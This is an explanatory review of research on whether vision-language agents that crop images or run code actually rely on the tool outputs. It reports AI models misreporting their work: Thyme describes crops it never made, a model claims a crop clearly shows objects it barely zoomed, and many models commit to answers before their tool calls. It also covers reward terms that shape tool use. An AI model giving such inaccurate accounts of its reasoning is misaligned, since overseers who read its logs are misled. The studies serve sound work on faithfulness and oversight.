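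Text-only experiments allow a stricter test, because software can check every written step. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on traces of a search algorithm and found that models trained on traces taken from other problems could match or beat models trained on the correct traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which uses school-style arithmetic problems, the share of correct answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% for problems with 15 operations to 31.6% for problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces on the longest problems passed all the superficial checks.

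A trained model can also write a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small language models trained on verifiably correct traces often did this. For one model, it happened in up to 51.8% of cases on one dataset and 5.5% on another. An interpreter that had computed the right value in the last step would have returned it.

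## What changes when the model that writes the code can see the image?

A model trained on traces can describe an enlarged crop that no software made. The agents that followed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, actually run code or a cropping tool on the photograph, sometimes several times, and receive the results before they answer. A reader gets the code that ran and the tool outputs. But because the model writes the answer itself, the answer may not depend on those outputs.

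Outsiders can't alter the tool outputs that o3 receives, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner enlarge parts of a photograph by passing coordinates to a cropping tool, while Thyme and CodeV write Python. All four have about 7 billion parameters.

### Who writes the answer?

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) print a complete run for the question "What is the color of the slippers?" The photograph, 2251 by 1500 pixels, shows a boat. CodeV writes that the slippers are small and near the centre of the boat, then writes code that crops a 200-by-100-pixel area and doubles its size. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running code, returns the enlarged crop. CodeV then writes that the slippers are blue and picks that option.

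ViperGPT's two equations become three. With zᵢ for the i-th piece of code and oᵢ for its output,

zᵢ = π(q, x, earlier code and outputs)

oᵢ = φ(x, zᵢ)

answer = π(q, x, all code and outputs)

The executor φ now supplies only the intermediate outputs, and the neural network π produces the answer from those outputs and the photograph x. CodeV could therefore have got "blue" from the crop, from the original photograph or from both. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* that merely writing a request to zoom in can make a model more confident in a guess it already had, regardless of what the crop shows.

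The design also lets CodeV look at the image and choose the answer "blue" before it requests the crop. Hiding the image from the generator prevented this.

A reader can still tell from the log which pixels the code returned, but needs to see the code as it ran, because CodeV's sandbox repairs small faults such as bad indentation and moves out-of-range coordinates to the edge of the image.

### Do the crops show the right object?

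Hou and colleagues tested this on V\*Bench, whose questions are about small details in large photographs. They gave GPT-4o each crop with the question and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object the question mentioned. If at least one crop did, they counted the tool use as faithful. By this measure, tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's right answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

They also report the share of all questions that a model answered both correctly and faithfully. HRBench-4K and HRBench-8K have questions about even larger pictures.

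| | V\*Bench: right | Right and faithful | HRBench-4K: right | Right and faithful | HRBench-8K: right | Right and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

Thyme scores so low mainly because it rarely runs any code. It called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its runs, and its reasoning often referred to a "cropped image" that it had never made. A reader can spot this from the log, which contains no crop.

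CodeV does much better on V\*Bench, where about 80% of its right answers came with a faithful crop. On HRBench-8K the share falls to 19%, although CodeV usually made one or two tool calls per question. It still answered 71.3% of those questions correctly, so it evidently didn't need to enlarge the object to name its colour or position.

The test is lenient enough that, for a question about whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, a crop of the woman alone passes. Hou and colleagues present a run on this question as an example of unfaithful tool use. The model described its first crop as showing only the woman's face and a wall. If that description is accurate, the crop would pass the test as worded, so the researchers judged this run by a stricter standard than their metric.

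In another of their unfaithful examples, the question is where a person stands relative to a recycling bin. The model writes that its second crop "now clearly shows" both the person and the bin, but it has hardly zoomed in. The crop covers 7,000 by 4,000 pixels of a 7,680 by 4,992 picture, or about 73% of it.

### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

These models learn to use tools by reinforcement learning. In CodeV's training, the model makes eight attempts at each question, and attempts that earn more than the group's average reward become more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, as it does when program generators are trained on right answers, an attempt that enlarged the slippers and one that enlarged the sea get the same credit for answering "blue".

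Hou and colleagues add a second term to the reward:

R = λ₁ × (answer score) + λ₂ × (average score of the tool outputs)

The weight λ₂ is smaller than λ₁, so the answer still matters most. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each tool output from the question and the output alone, without reading CodeV's code or reasoning. Under its printed instructions, the judge gives a picture 1 if it clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse, such as repeating a crop that does nothing, gets a negative score. For questions that need no visual search, the tool score stays close to zero unless there is something to penalise.

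Here are four invented attempts at one question, scored with both rewards, using λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5. An attempt without code gets a tool score of zero. The "push" is the attempt's reward minus the group's average.

| Attempt | Reward for answer only | Push | CodeV's reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, crop of the object | 1 | +0.25 | 1.5 | +0.47 |
| Right answer, crop of something else | 1 | +0.25 | 1.125 | +0.09 |
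| Right answer, no code | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Wrong answer, crop of the object | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.53 |

The answer-only reward reinforces the first three attempts equally. CodeV's reward reinforces the attempt with the useful crop most. It also reinforces a useless crop slightly more than no crop, because the judge gives 0.25 even when nothing matches.

Training that rewards only correct answers can fail to distinguish good crops from bad ones and, worse, can teach a model to stop writing code. When Hou and colleagues began with an ordinary VLM, its attempts that used code were right less often than its direct answers. The reward therefore favoured skipping the code, and the model quickly began reasoning in text alone. They then trained the model on 333,000 worked examples of image code before using the reward, but rewarding only accuracy still eventually led it back to text.

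The drift reduced accuracy only slightly. The model trained on accuracy alone scored 82.7% on V\*Bench and CodeV scored 84.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 191. When crops make so little difference to accuracy, a reward for correct answers does little to preserve them. Rewarding the model for each tool call doesn't solve the problem either. *FaithEyes* (2026) observes that such a bonus makes calls more frequent without making their outputs more useful.

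CodeV's high faithfulness score of 68% calls for some caution for a related reason. The training reward depended on a judge checking whether a crop contained at least one object from the question, and the test used a different judge to check almost the same thing. The score therefore shows that CodeV learned to produce such crops well enough to satisfy a second judge. But a model could produce perfect crops to earn the reward and still answer from the original photograph.

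### Changing what the tools return

Hou and colleagues tampered with CodeV's crops on V\*Bench to find out whether the model uses them. They masked every returned image, replaced it with noise, replaced it with a random crop from elsewhere, or removed it. They recorded how often the model's behaviour changed, and the ranges given here cover all four kinds of tampering.

| | Reasoning text changed | Later tool use changed | Answer changed |
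|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs during inference". The first two columns support a version of this. CodeV's reasoning clearly responds to the tool outputs, and it often tries again when a crop is useless. DeepEyes mostly writes the same text when given a blank image, which is strong evidence that its text doesn't describe the crop.

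The last column is much weaker. For each kind of tampering, CodeV changed its answer on only 15 to 18 of 191 questions, and DeepEyes on 9 to 11. The difference between the two models is small enough to be chance for any single kind of tampering. The figures also don't separate right answers that became wrong from wrong ones that became right.

According to Hou and colleagues, when the crop failed, CodeV often reasoned in text or answered directly instead. That fits a model that uses its crops but rarely needs them. Such a model could often give the same answer without the crop, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the crop played no part in the normal run. It does mean that a reader who sees the crop and then the word "blue" can't assume that the colour came from the crop. With a ViperGPT program, the reader could check in the code whether it did.

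### Are the crops enough to answer from?

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* sets a harder test than CodeV's. GPT-4o receives the question with only the crops and their positions, and the crops count as sufficient if it can answer correctly from them. They count as relevant if GPT-4o judges that they support everything in the model's answer. The study compares DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner with a model trained by its own method, SCCM (Sufficient-Component Cause Model learning). These are the results on V\*Bench:

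| | Relevant, all questions | Sufficient, all questions | Sufficient, attributes | Sufficient, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | 85.4% | 19.4% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SCCM | 61.3% | 75.9% | 89.6% | 55.3% |

DeepEyes's crops usually show enough to tell what colour an object is. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the crops were sufficient only 19.4% of the time, yet DeepEyes answered 86.8% of those questions correctly. Its crops covered 0.7% of the photograph on average, so they often left out one of the two objects. The lenient test in *CodeV* passes a crop that shows only one of them, even though the answer must have drawn on something other than the crop.

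People who labelled the same V\*Bench runs agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time. They rated somewhat more crops as relevant (37% of Pixel-Reasoner's, for example, when GPT-4o rated 26% of them relevant), but their ratings put the three models in the same order.

The study's interventions compare crops with text. In one condition GPT-4o inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning, and in the other the researchers swapped the crop for a misplaced one. This is the change in V\*Bench accuracy, in percentage points:

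| | Mistake in the text | Misplaced crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| SCCM | −17.8 | −3.7 |

On HRBench-8K, misplaced crops changed DeepEyes's accuracy by +0.1 and Pixel-Reasoner's by −0.6. The paper concludes that the models largely ignore visual evidence. But misplacing a crop is a milder change than altering the text. GPT-4o was instructed to make the altered text support one of the wrong options, such as "the cart is black" when the cart is green. A misplaced crop usually shows nothing relevant, so it removes support for the right answer without supporting a wrong one. The visual equivalent of the altered text would be a crop showing a black cart. The experiment also left the text unchanged when it changed the crop, so the model could still read any sentence that described the original crop.

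The small effect of misplaced crops nevertheless agrees with the results in *CodeV*. The two groups used different crops and measures, but both found that a wrong crop seldom turns a right answer from DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner into a wrong one.

SCCM tries to make the crops matter more by rewarding crops that would be enough by themselves:

R = (right answer) + (correct format) + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if a judge model can answer correctly from the crops and 0 otherwise. The factor m is the average amount of image data returned across the attempts at a question, divided by the amount in this attempt, so smaller crops receive a higher reward. Without m, the model "cropped" the whole photograph twice per question. When the reward merely encouraged the use of crops, the crops were sufficient for only 7.9% of V\*Bench questions.

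With the full reward, a misplaced crop lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, or about seven questions. This is the only statistically significant visual effect on V\*Bench as a whole in the main experiment. It is more informative than SCCM's high sufficiency score, because the reward directly encouraged sufficiency. Still, the model kept almost all its accuracy when the crop meant to serve as evidence was misplaced. The study found no consistent link between faithfulness and accuracy across models and question types, so a benchmark score can't substitute for either test.

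### Models that react strongly to a wrong crop

In 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the replacement test on six open models. They also compared each model's accuracy with tools to its accuracy when told to answer directly. Mini-o3 is trained to make many tool calls in a row, and Qwen3-VL is a general model family whose training included cropping. The table gives the results on V\*Bench in percentage points.

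| | Gain from having tools | Change when every crop is random | Runs that hit the limit on tool calls, with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0% |
| Thyme | +3.0 | −1.0 | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | +3.6 | −2.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | −48.2 | 50.3% |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | −64.2 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | −60.7 | 59.2% |

The first three rows replicate the earlier findings, but the last three contradict any general claim that such models ignore their tool outputs. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often detected that the crop didn't match the one they had specified, requested another, and continued until they ran out of calls.

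The drop in accuracy overstates how much the models needed the evidence. Mini-o3 got 82.3% right with no tools and 23.6% with random crops, so most of the loss came from its reaction to the bad crops. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal. A model's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on its tools working properly, even when only a few questions require the evidence they provide.

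Crops mattered more on VisualProbe, a harder benchmark of small details, where tools raised Mini-o3's score from 33.7% to 55.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 36.9% to 48.6%. A model that can't read a detail in the original image has little else to base its answer on.

To isolate what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues stopped a run partway and read off the probabilities that the model gave to each answer option. The "gap" is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They measured it after the real crop and again after a random crop in its place:

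visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

Both readings follow the same tool call, so comparing them cancels out the effect of the call itself. On V\*Bench, DeepEyes became surer of the right answer after either crop. The gap rose by an average of 0.412 after the real crop and 0.359 after the random one, so only 0.053 of the rise depended on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the benefit came from what the crop showed. However, 64% of its calls came when the gap was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for the crop to increase it.

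They then sorted the runs with tool calls into three groups. "Calling without looking" covers runs in which the model was sure before its first call or no crop helped. "Looking without planning" covers runs with a useful crop in which the model either kept calling after it was sure or used up its calls. The rest are "calibrated".

| | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
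|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The calibrated runs accounted for more than half of the accuracy gain in each of the three models that improved. This follows partly from the definition, because the gap measures movement towards the correct option, and a run can be calibrated only if some crop moved the model that way. A crop that misled the model counts as "calling without looking", even though the model used it, so the size of that group doesn't measure how often models ignore what they see.

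Other evidence suggests that many of its calls did not explain how it reached its answers. In about 58% of these runs, the model had already committed to its final answer in the text before the first call, compared with 28% of calibrated runs. Zooming in to confirm an answer is reasonable, but a reader would naturally mistake the crop for the source of the answer.

### Better tools or better eyesight?

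Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy without improving its use of tools, because training on thousands of picture questions may also make it better at reading pictures unaided. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the two by testing the model at 21 points in training, both with a cropping tool and without. By simple arithmetic,

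gain with tools = gain without tools + change in the difference that tools make

In an invented example, a model's accuracy rises from 66% to 81% with tools and from 70% to 80% without them. Of the 15 points it gains with tools, 10 also appear when it can't crop. The other 5 come from a change in the tools' effect, from lowering accuracy by 4 points to raising it by 1. That change may come from crops that help the model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, or merely from fewer cases in which having the tool spoils an answer it would have got right.

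Ma and colleagues applied this to two Qwen models on six benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the model's own ability. The rest came mainly from tool use doing less harm, and the models made little progress in using crops to correct mistakes. They describe this as learning to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them". The finding covers only cropping, and Mini-o3's large gain on VisualProbe shows that it doesn't hold for every model and benchmark.

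*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more radically by training a model that never receives a crop. Its method, TextCall, replaces every returned image with a short text saying that the output was skipped, in both training and testing. This avoids the disruption that replacing crops only at test time can cause in a model trained to use them. After training on 65,000 examples, TextCall scored 78.0% on V\*Bench, against 78.5% for a matched model that did receive its crops. Averaged over six benchmarks, TextCall scored 71.2% and the matched model 69.8%.

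Shao and colleagues argue that the useful part of a tool call is the text written before the crop arrives, which names what to look for and where. To test this, they gave Gemini 3 Flash different parts of 1,000 training examples and had it answer the questions:

| What Gemini received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Question | 51.2% |
| Question and image | 73.5% |
| Question and the text and code written before the crop came back | 73.1% |
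| All of these | 79.4% |

The model could see the photograph when it wrote this text, so the text can include a description of the scene or even a strong hint at the answer. The result shows that the text already contains much of the visual information before the crop is made, but not that the model wrote the text without using the photograph.

A larger problem with taking TextCall as proof that crops are redundant is that tool training didn't improve the results. The same base model, answering directly with no tool training, scored 80.6% on V\*Bench and averaged 73.9% on the six benchmarks, and both tool-trained models did worse. The comparison therefore can't show whether crops are essential to a gain, and we can infer little from it about cases such as VisualProbe, where tools clearly help. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to one base model, one set of training data and one random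 seed.

TextCall still shows how generated code can mislead as an explanation. In one run it writes code to crop the lower-left part of a street scene, receives no picture, and correctly reports that a motorcyclist's helmet is white. A reader shown only the code and the answer could not tell this run from one in which the model examined the enlarged helmet. Shao and colleagues also saw the drift away from tools return in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model that received crops had stopped calling tools by step 300, while TextCall eventually settled at a call rate of about 75%.

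### Outputs the model can't get by looking

All these tests concern cropping, where the tool returns part of a picture the model already has. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists two other kinds of visual tool: those that turn part of a picture into words, such as text recognition, and those that aid reasoning by showing its steps on the picture. A measured distance or a position in a 3D reconstruction may be much harder to get from the original image than the contents of a crop, so a model has more reason to use that kind of output.

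In the experiment with Gemma on spatial questions, access to segmentation and 3D models helped more than running code did. This suggests that Gemma used what those models returned, since they would probably not have helped otherwise. But nobody replaced their outputs to find out which answers depended on them.

Models can also err in the other direction by believing a tool that is wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 1,000 tool calls. In 309 of them, the tool output was wrong but the agent would have answered correctly just before the call. After the call, 43 of those answers (13.9%) had become wrong. The figure is rough, because a VLM judged the outputs and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on 35% of the calls. In the other 86%, the agent kept its correct answer. This helps accuracy, but the tool output in the log then contradicts the answer, and no line of code shows how the model chose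 between them.

No comparable test exists for o3 or the closed models that came after it. Wang and colleagues couldn't run their test on o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI didn't give outsiders the probabilities of the answer options or a way to replace a tool output during a run. Being able to replace tool outputs would be enough for the simplest version of the test, in which researchers return a random crop, as Wang and colleagues did with Mini-o3, and record whether the answer changes.
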